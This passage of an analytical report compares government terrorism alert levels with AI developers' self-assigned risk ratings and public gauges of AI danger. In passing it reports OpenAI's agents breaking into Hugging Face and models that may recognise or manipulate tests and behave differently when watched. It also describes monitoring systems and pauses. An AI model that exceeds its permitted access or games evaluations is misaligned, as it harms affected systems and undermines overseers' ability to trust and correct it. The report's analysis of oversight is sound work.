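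*Terrorism threats add to Americans' air travel concerns this holiday season* (O'Connor, 2026) reports DHS's position on that advisory, which was that there were "no credible threats to U.S. aviation at this time." DHS's own rules therefore did not call for an alert, but it had created the bulletin for just this situation, in which officials see a worrying trend but know of no plot. The one good argument for keeping quiet was that publicity could help al-Qaeda. A pro-al-Qaeda outlet republished CNN's report beside an image of the September 11 attacks, as proof that the group was being taken seriously. Secrecy did not prevent this, though, because the advisory leaked within days.

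### What a missing warning tells people

Too many false alarms make warnings less believable, and too many attacks without warning make the absence of an alert less reassuring. In the office owner example, an attack had a 1 percent chance in any month, and the government warned before 80 percent of attacks. Of 10,000 months, 9,425 would have no alert, and only 20 of those would have an attack. A month without an alert would therefore usefully lower the owner's estimate of the chance of an attack from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

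Suppose instead that the government warned before only 20 percent of attacks. There would then be 80 attacks in the 9,485 months without an alert, and the owner's estimate would stay above 0.8 percent. If the government never warned, the absence of an alert would leave the estimate at exactly 1 percent. That has been the situation with NTAS since 2011: no alert has ever been in force, including on the days of attacks, so the absence of one is no reassurance.

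Officials also risk less by staying silent than by raising a false alarm. An orange alert led to overtime bills and complaints from mayors, while withholding a warning did not. Silence can look just as political as an alarm, though. In 2004 critics suspected the White House of raising the alert to help the president, and in 2026 they suspected it of hiding the danger from a war the president had started. A written rule would have helped in both cases. For example, DHS could have committed to publishing a bulletin within a few days of any major US military action, even if only to state that it knew of no specific threat.

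There is little reason to think a bulletin would have stopped the attacks of March 2026, because the men who carried them out had apparently acted without attracting attention, and earlier bulletins asked the public for little beyond vigilance. But without a bulletin, the public lost a dated official assessment that people could compare with later events.

### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia kept standing levels of the kind that the United States gave up. The table compares their scales.

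| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| In public use since | August 2006 | November 2015, replacing an older scale |
| Levels, from lowest | Low, moderate, substantial, severe, critical | Not expected, possible, probable, expected, certain |
| Who sets the level | The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of analysts from several agencies based at MI5, the domestic security service | The head of ASIO, the domestic security service |
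| Changes of the national level | 18 (nine up, nine down) | Two (one down, one up) |
| Levels used | Substantial, severe, critical | Possible, probable |
| Latest level | Severe, since April 30, 2026 | Probable, as of December 2025 |

The British figures cover international terrorism until July 2019 and all forms of terrorism after that. Northern Ireland has a separate level, which was substantial in 2026.

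Britain lowered its threat level as often as it raised it. Over two decades, the level was critical four times, for two to four days each time and 13 days in all. The rest of the time was split fairly evenly between substantial, meaning an attack is "likely," and severe, meaning one is "highly likely." The longest period at substantial ran from February 2022 to April 2026, when the level rose to severe after an attack in Golders Green, a part of London with a large Jewish community.

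One reason Britain could move its level more freely is that most changes do not automatically require more security. The government publishes a separate response scale for public bodies, with three steps: normal, heightened and exceptional. Substantial and severe both correspond to heightened, so when analysts revise their estimate from one to the other, public buildings do not automatically get more guards. Only critical brings the exceptional response, which has never lasted more than a few days. In May 2017, for example, soldiers took over some guard duties so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. The American scale did not separate the threat estimate from the response in this way.

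The British system probably also benefits from having civil servants and intelligence officers set the level based on the evidence. In the United States, the secretary of homeland security, a political appointee, decides after consulting the White House. The British analysts can still be wrong, but the public has less reason to suspect that the prime minister is timing changes for political reasons.

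Britain's system has also survived the event that American officials most feared, an attack soon after the level was lowered. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, officials raised the level to critical on May 23, 2017, and lowered it to severe on May 27. A week later three men killed eight people around London Bridge, and Sky News asked whether lowering the level had been a mistake. The question was fair, but officials had not given an all-clear, since severe still meant that an attack was highly likely. That September they raised the level to critical after a bombing on a London train and lowered it again two days later.

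The British scale also has weaknesses. At least seven of the nine increases came after an attack or the discovery of a plot, including the 2006 airliner plot that led the United States to use red, so the level is a better guide to how officials have reacted than to what is about to happen. It has no expiry date, although analysts review it regularly. Britain has never set its national level to either of the bottom two, just as the United States never used green or blue. "Likely" and "highly likely" have no published percentage and no clear time period, so a year without an attack neither confirms nor refutes them. At every level, the government asks the public only to stay vigilant and report suspicions to the police.

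Australia's older scale looked much more like the American one. It stayed at medium from 2003 until September 2014, when the government raised it to high because of the Islamic State. Stevens and colleagues surveyed people in New South Wales in 2007 and 2010, while the level was medium, so they had no change of level to respond to. The new scale of 2015 began at probable and stayed there for seven years.

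In November 2022 Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, lowered Australia's threat level to possible. He explained publicly that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had become less able to inspire attacks in Australia, but warned that the danger had not disappeared. In August 2024 he raised the level again, citing a growing number of Australians who were quickly turning to extremism. The level changed only twice in eleven years, but Australia did lower it after seven years, while the United States never went below yellow.

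Burgess also made the level easier to check. In 2024 he said that probable meant a greater than 50 percent chance of an attack, or of planning for one, in the next 12 months, whereas HSPD-3 had defined orange only as a "high" risk. But planning is much more common than attacks and the public may never hear of it, so a quiet year would not show that he had been wrong. In December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The level was at probable before the attack and stayed there afterward. Like the British, the Australian authorities mainly ask the public to stay alert and report anything suspicious, in their case to a national hotline.

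## Risk levels that AI developers assign to their own models, 2023–2026

AI developers rate the risks of their own products, unlike terrorism analysts, who rate threats from other people. Since 2023 several developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A developer that concludes its model has reached a threshold is supposed to apply the safeguards the framework specifies for it.

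*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) treats forcing a company to decide in advance how it will respond as the main purpose of risk levels. The designers of the color scale wanted the same from agencies and cities in 2002 but never got it.

### The schemes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and a package of safeguards for each, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since October 2024, ASL has referred only to safeguards, and Anthropic separately lists the capabilities that require them.

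OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 with four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. In April 2025 the company cut the levels to two, High and Critical, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

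Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google thought a later version might reach the critical level within months and sped up its work on safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones, which most resemble the old color scale.

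The table compares the rules of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which have announced several threshold crossings.

| | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research | High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
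| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Written criteria | A definition of each threshold, but no fixed tests | A definition of each threshold |
| What a level obliges | Company plans for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: sufficient safeguards during development as well |
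| Outside check | Required only in certain cases; some outside testing before release | Some outside testing before release |
| Direction of changes | Up | Up |
| Recent ratings | Known weapons: crossed (September 2026). Novel weapons and automated research: not crossed (November 2026). Misalignment risk: "low" | High in biology and chemistry (GPT-5.6, July 2026). Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

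### Ratings that rise and do not fall

OpenAI's ratings climbed quickly once they started to move:

- In 2025 the company decided to treat ChatGPT agent, and then the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology and chemistry (OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*).
- In March 2026 it released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records.
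- In May it applied both High ratings to a model in its Instant line for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*.
- In July it gave both ratings to all three versions of GPT-5.6, but none reached Critical or the High threshold for self-improvement (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*).
- On September 1 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model at that level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

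None of these changes lowered a rating. Failing to come down was a serious fault in the color scale, but it is less of one here. A terrorist threat can pass when a plot collapses or a worrying holiday ends, but a model that can break into a protected system this month will still be able to do so next month. Lowering its rating would make sense only if the developer had overestimated the model, or if defenses elsewhere had improved enough to make the ability less dangerous.

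OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so if Astra's successors are at least as good at hacking, they will all be rated Critical and the rating will stop distinguishing between them. Commercial aviation spent more than four years at orange for a different reason, but with a similar result. OpenAI seems aware of the problem. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company said it would revise the framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models.

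Anthropic publishes one rating that could fall as well as rise, because it depends on how models behave and how well the company controls them. It rates alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, Anthropic said it had judged this risk to be "very low" for an earlier model, Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rated the risk "low." Anthropic said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

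Anthropic deserves credit for publicly raising the risk level when no new threshold required it to. But the change resembles most increases in Britain's terrorism level, which came after an attack or the discovery of a plot. Like HSPD-3's adjectives, "low" and "very low" have no probabilities attached in the system card's summary, so readers can see that Anthropic is more worried than before but not how worried it is.

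### The levels that disappeared

DHS never used green or blue, and the 2009 task force wanted to cut the five levels to three. OpenAI made a similar cut in 2025, when it removed low and medium. Unlike green and blue, those levels had been used, since medium was the highest score at which OpenAI would release a model. OpenAI explained that the two remaining thresholds "map to specific operational commitments." This is a good reason, because a level like green or blue, which requires no action from anyone, is of little use.

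Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe the company's current safeguards but no longer defines future levels. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make for a model's safety. As a result, outsiders no longer know in advance what Anthropic will do and have to wait for the argument before judging whether it is good.

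### How much the triggers leave to judgment

The best AI thresholds are far more specific than anything in HSPD-3. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

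An outsider can see from OpenAI's reports what changed between July and September 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could find flaws and build pieces of an attack but could not complete one by itself against hardened targets. It then reported that Astra could complete one. The federal terrorism plan of January 2001 was similar in that each step up recorded a particular finding. Deciding which targets count as "hardened" still takes judgment, but another expert with access to the model could test the claim.

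Anthropic also defines its weapons thresholds in detail. A model crosses the one for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead and produce a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Deciding when the evidence is strong enough is difficult, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these assessments "ultimately" a matter of "vibes."

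Mowshowitz quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, in which teams of specialists worked on difficult projects with the model. Graders estimated that matching the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but he wanted to know what number would have meant it had. GAO had made nearly the same complaint about how DHS used HSPD-3's four questions. He thinks most of Anthropic's decisions turn out well, so his objection is mainly that nobody could predict them.

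Capability thresholds measure what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to misuse it. They therefore avoid HSPD-3's mistake of combining probability and severity in one word, but a hospital or a bank cannot learn from a rating of High how likely an attack has become. Caputo and colleagues propose basing the tiers on expected harm, using estimates of both probability and severity where possible.

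Specific triggers also miss harms that nobody thought to name. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only particular harms that OpenAI can identify and measure in advance. An incident in the summer of 2026 supported his objection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, since Astra, the first model to receive that rating, was not involved. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework.

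Persuasion is another example. OpenAI removed it from its voluntary framework in 2025 and said it would handle the subject through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI's announcement (2026) described as explaining how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its contents include a risk tier for "harmful manipulation," so the subject returned about thirteen months after its removal, in a document written with regulators in mind.

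### The threshold that kept moving

The hardest threshold to define has been automated research, the point at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of the automation.

Dramatic acceleration means double the usual rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring the gain of two ordinary years, which is nine times nine, or 81-fold.

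Anthropic specified in July 2026 that the comparison must hold against both the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because there would be no strong reason to expect further acceleration.

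Mowshowitz reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz thinks that decision was wrong.

He has a point, since it is hard to be confident that the true figure is below 2 when the estimate is 1.9 and the range reaches 3. But speeding up research is not the same as doubling the overall rate of progress, as the July revision makes clear. Anthropic may have applied its definition correctly, but it also wrote the definition, changed the wording in April and again in July, and then decided whether it had been met. A company in that position can be sincere and still struggle to persuade people, as Ridge did when he said in 2003 that the threshold for orange had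 risen.

### Rules that loosened near a threshold

Critics say Anthropic weakened its obligations as they were about to become expensive. The company's changelog contains some evidence for this, but it also records changes that made the policy stricter, including new thresholds in 2024 and 2025.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

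The most awkwardly timed change came on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was many people getting past the model's restrictions, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model did not change the risk much. This argument is plausible for the risk from amateurs, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic was not about to release a model under the standard.

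The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. The previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had begun by recalling a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promised to follow those recommendations if others did not.

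Anthropic's reason for moving away from hard commitments is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might if rivals did not make similar commitments. He expected the change to upset some people.

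The argument about rivals is partly right, since a pause by one company does not remove the risk from the others. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, most obviously against competitors. A promise that lapses when rivals press ahead will probably lapse in the cases it was meant for. Anthropic also made the change two weeks after telling the public that ruling out its automated-research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

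As with the August 2004 terrorism alert, that timing looks suspicious but has a possible innocent explanation. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required a written case on the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had just published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, so it probably was not escaping an imminent pause.

Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. It defines "highly capable" as having crossed the automated-research threshold, so both firm promises depend on the rating that is hardest to determine.

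OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on the company's April 2025 revision, highlighted its statement that it might do so if a rival released a high-risk system. OpenAI's 2023 rule was also stricter on paper, because a model that still scored high with its safeguards in place could not go on sale. Since 2025 the test has been whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more room for judgment.

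### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A rating can still lead a company to disrupt its own work. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating only on September 1.

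By August 18 the company had also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New systems that monitor models for dangerous actions were using about a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitored.

The rating affected OpenAI more directly than any orange alert affected DHS. DHS had to persuade thousands of cities and companies it could not command, while OpenAI could order its own staff to stop. The framework was not the only reason, since OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in, but the rating determined which model's work had to meet the strictest rules.

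The episode also exposed a problem that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in April 2025, which was that the company had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was working out much of its response while the work was paused, including tighter isolation of test systems and wider monitoring. It could do this in weeks because, unlike the designers of the color scale, it controlled everyone involved.

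The pause ended on September 3, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, two days after the company confirmed the rating and 27 days after it first raised the possibility. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited group of organizations and would reach all paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. OpenAI said it had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

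Under HSPD-3, the red alert level was not meant to last, and DHS used it for three days on one set of flights. OpenAI's top level, Critical, now applies to a product on general sale. This is consistent with the company's 2025 rules, which never made Critical a ban on release, although a reader who knew only the word would probably expect one.

### Who checks the developer's rating

DHS officials found it safer to leave a level high, but AI developers usually have a commercial interest in a low rating, because a higher one brings safeguards that cost money, delay releases and annoy customers. Newman and colleagues point out that regulators don't let food and drug makers be the sole judges of their products' safety. They found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set its cyberattack threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

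The published ratings contain no clear evidence that a company lowered one for business reasons. OpenAI has repeatedly rated models on the cautious side, and a high rating for hacking ability also promotes a model as powerful. When it announced Astra's release, OpenAI listed a perfect score on a test of cyberattack skills among the model's achievements. Still, outsiders can see only the ratings and evidence that companies chose to publish.

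A company can limit the conflict by controlling who gets the model instead of arguing about the rating. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and approved organizations can apply for it. DHS adopted a similar approach late, when it began to issue alerts for single industries instead of the whole country.

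Outside checks are weak. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. METR worked without payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic gave METR's testers only limited information and could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary and published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research.

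Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain a full public review from outsiders when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the published version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. This rule is partly circular, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is the judgment that most needs checking.

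Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, has been able to demand a review in other cases. It must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. These protections are better than the consensus of presidential appointees that Ridge relied on, but they depend on the trust being willing to use them.

Unlike DHS, developers can test what they are rating, which is a large advantage. But this advantage may shrink, since a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched would be more like an adversary than a product. Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing," and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

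### What a rating tells everyone else

The color scale was meant for the whole public, while AI risk ratings mainly govern what the developer does. Most people therefore have nothing to do when a rating rises, and public indifference would not show that the scheme had failed. Companies that might become targets do have reason to act. In its August 7 notice, OpenAI told them that a new and more dangerous kind of model was coming and listed what it was doing about it, but gave no steps for a hospital or a water company to take.

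The notice came early, while Astra was still unavailable to attackers. It also named the ability that worried the company, which no national orange alert did. But state officials had told GAO in 2004 that they most wanted to know what was threatened, when, and what to do. An organization reading about Critical capability in August 2026 learned a good deal about the danger but almost nothing about how to respond.

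## Public gauges of AI danger as a whole, 2018–2026

Developers rate one model at a time, but other groups have tried to rate AI danger as a whole, much as the color scale did for terrorism. Two researchers put AI on a six-color scale of global catastrophes in 2018, a Swiss business school has run an AI clock since 2024, and a think tank published a survey of national security experts in September 2026.

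### Six colors for every catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a color scale for anything that could wipe out humanity or kill more than a billion people in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, published in the journal *Futures* in January 2018. Alexey Turchin worked at a life-extension foundation in Moscow and David Denkenberger at Tennessee State University. They modeled the scale on the Torino scale, which rates the danger from asteroids, and took the action for each color from an earlier classification.

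| Color | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Action called for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programs, such as a carbon tax | Eruption of a supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
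| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, heavy regulation | AI that humans cannot control |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962, but larger |

They preferred a color to a number because extinction has no past frequency to measure and experts' estimates for new technologies often conflict. They wanted one scale for all risks because they thought policymakers worried too much about small risks, such as asteroids, and too little about AI.

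They also argued that the right response depends little on the exact probability. An asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth, they wrote, would need nearly the same effort as one with a 25 percent chance. But their scale has a cutoff at 10 percent. If the asteroid were large enough to kill everyone, it would be orange at 5 percent and red at 25 percent, and the actions they recommend for those colors are very different.

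Critics of HSPD-3 objected in 2002 to combining probability and severity in one level. Turchin and Denkenberger combined them on purpose, because they expected governments and the public to react similarly to extinction and to a disaster that left some survivors. They converted smaller disasters into a risk of extinction by assuming that a catastrophe with more than a billion victims had at least a 1 in 100 chance of ending in extinction, and that a collapse of civilization had a 1 in 10 chance.

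Their rating for the food supply shows how the conversion works. They put the chance of losing a tenth of the world's harvest at about 1 percent a year, or about 63 percent over a century. Multiplying that by 1 in 100 gives an extinction risk of about 0.6 percent, which is in the orange band, and they rated it orange. HSPD-3 had no such rule. But a planner still couldn't tell from the color which precautions to take, since engineered pandemics are also orange and stored grain would do little to prevent one.

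AI's rating doesn't follow from the rule. The main table lists AI under red, at 10 to 100 percent, but a chart in the same article, which plots each disaster's probability against its size, puts it at 1 to 10 percent, the same as engineered pandemics. Turchin and Denkenberger allowed adjustments for severity and urgency, and their explanation stresses that AI might destroy all life on Earth and spread through the universe. They also wrote that experts could agree on red without being able to estimate the probability. The rating therefore reflects their judgment that AI is the worst danger on the list. They may be right, but going by their own chart, a reader who took red to mean at least a 10 percent chance of extinction would be misled.

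It is hard to see what evidence would lower AI's rating. The chart's probabilities assume that nobody tries to prevent the disaster, so on a strict reading even successful safety research would not change it. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, an online post about the article, Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that a group of experts agree on the colors and announce them, but did not name a group or set a date for review.

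They expected the public to respond by voting and donating, and did not think household preparations mattered much. The actions in the table are for governments. Heavy regulation is an obvious response to a dangerous technology, but some of the other actions, such as rationing and population control, fit AI badly.

Neither the article nor the post reports any test of how readers understood the colors, and the closest evidence is the comments under the post. One reader singled out the chart of probability and size as helpful. Others noticed that the posted version showed AI killing only humans, which Turchin and Denkenberger corrected. A few comments are weak evidence, but these readers were using the two measures separately, as the American Psychological Association had recommended in 2002.

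### A clock that has only moved forward

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger complained that the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' gauge of how close humanity is to catastrophe, communicated "only emotional impact." The business school IMD (2024) copied the clock in September 2024, launching an AI Safety Clock set at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight stands for the point at which AI outside human control could do humanity significant harm.

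A team at IMD's center for digital and AI transformation, directed by Professor Michael Wade, sets the clock. The team considers how well AI systems reason, how independently they operate, how far they can act on the physical world, regulation, and the safety policies of AI companies. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the team uses its own research, expert opinion and a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. IMD does not explain how it converts all this into minutes, so an outsider could not reproduce a reading.

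The table gives every reading up to September 2026, with some of the reasons in IMD (2025) and IMD (2026).

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents, the rise of Chinese models, closer ties with defense |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models, US deregulation, companies putting sales before safety |
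| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, wide use of agents by companies, AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 | Four flagship models in 25 days, agents in mainstream software, military pressure to remove safeguards |

IMD's clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in 18 months and never moved back. At that average pace it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028, although IMD denies that it is predicting a date. The scale ends at midnight, and the clock has already moved more than a third of the way there from its starting point. IMD has not said what it would do if AI kept improving but the harm did not come.

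The comparison with the Doomsday Clock can also mislead. ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that the older clock has moved forward 18 times and back eight times. It was farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, and closest in 2026, at 85 seconds, partly because of AI. Someone who knew that history could take IMD's 18 minutes to mean that AI was less threatening than nuclear war was in 1991. IMD presumably doesn't mean this, since its clock defines midnight differently and started at a different setting. When Wade announced the first reading, he had to explain in words that the world was moving from "medium risk to one of high risk."

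IMD's written explanations are more informative than the minutes, but they cover many topics. The article on the March 2026 change discusses layoffs, the greater exposure of women's jobs to automation, chip exports and humanoid robots. Some of these are only distantly related to AI escaping human control, and IMD does not say how much each one counted.

Wade says effective regulation could slow or reverse the clock. This is more than Turchin and Denkenberger offered, but Wade doesn't specify which laws would be needed or how well they would have to work. The European Union had begun enforcing its AI law by March 2026, while the United States was moving away from regulation, and the clock went forward.

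IMD named some things that might cause the next move, including agents that operate continuously across organizations with little human oversight, and models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on September 1 OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for cybersecurity. On September 5, IMD's page still showed 18 minutes. The reading had not changed since March, which was not unusual, since the previous two changes had each come six or seven months after the one before. But a gauge updated twice a year is a poor way to learn about a sudden danger. The page's Q&A still described OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, as "recently introduced."

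The clock is for the public, policymakers and business leaders, and at its launch Wade called on governments and technology companies to act. But a change of two or four minutes does not correspond to a particular step for any of them to take. Under an orange alert, federal agencies at least had a list of measures to consider. IMD would probably reply that it wants to raise awareness and start discussions. That is a reasonable aim, but its account of the clock does not describe any test of whether readers became more aware or understood what 18 minutes meant. The account also says, without giving evidence, that the Doomsday Clock has been effective in raising awareness of nuclear risks.

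### The AI Risk Barometer

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, launched the AI Risk Barometer in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The barometer is a survey of people who work in national security, with no dial or color. IST's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists what it was meant to measure, including when respondents expect AI to match or surpass humans, how likely they think a catastrophic loss of control is, and how much risk they would accept for AI's benefits.

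Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs IST's work on AI security policy, said IST asked this group because national security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about the risks. The project's model was the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to decide whether the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was low enough to proceed. IST wanted to know what chance of catastrophe from AI today's officials would tolerate.

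The results came out in early September 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 111 people answered between late April and mid-July. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, present the findings, which IST gathered with the Forecasting Research Institute:

- A majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable.
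- Respondents leaned toward caution over speed, and would not choose to prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose systems.
- They disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, and about what form it would take.
- They thought the government lacked an independent capacity to test AI systems.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* also reports that 87 percent of survey respondents thought AI could infer sensitive information from open or commercially available sources, but only 6 percent ranked this among the top three threats to national security.

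The finding about acceptable risk is the closest the Barometer comes to a single reading. Its advantage over the color scale and the clock is that readers know whose judgment it reflects and what standard that judgment is compared with, since each respondent sets their own. But it measures opinion, so it can change when the danger has not. A person who puts the risk at 5 percent and would accept 1 percent counts toward the majority, but would drop out of it if they later decided that 6 percent was acceptable. A later survey could therefore give a lower reading because AI had become safer or because officials had grown used to the risk. IST would have to publish the estimates and the tolerances separately to show which had happened.

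The sample is also hard to judge. The foreword says its size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction," but a larger sample does not correct a bias in who agrees to answer. Officials who already worry about AI may be more willing to take a long survey about losing control of it. The majority is still notable because people who work in national security have strong reasons to want powerful AI before their rivals get it.

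In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, ask the government and AI companies to build the capacity to test AI systems independently. This request is more specific than anything IMD asks for, but it does not depend on the survey's result and would make sense even if only a third of respondents had found the risk unacceptable. Only one survey has been published, so there has been no change for anyone to respond to. The Barometer also measures what its respondents think, not how publishing their views affects other people.

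### Proposals for government warnings

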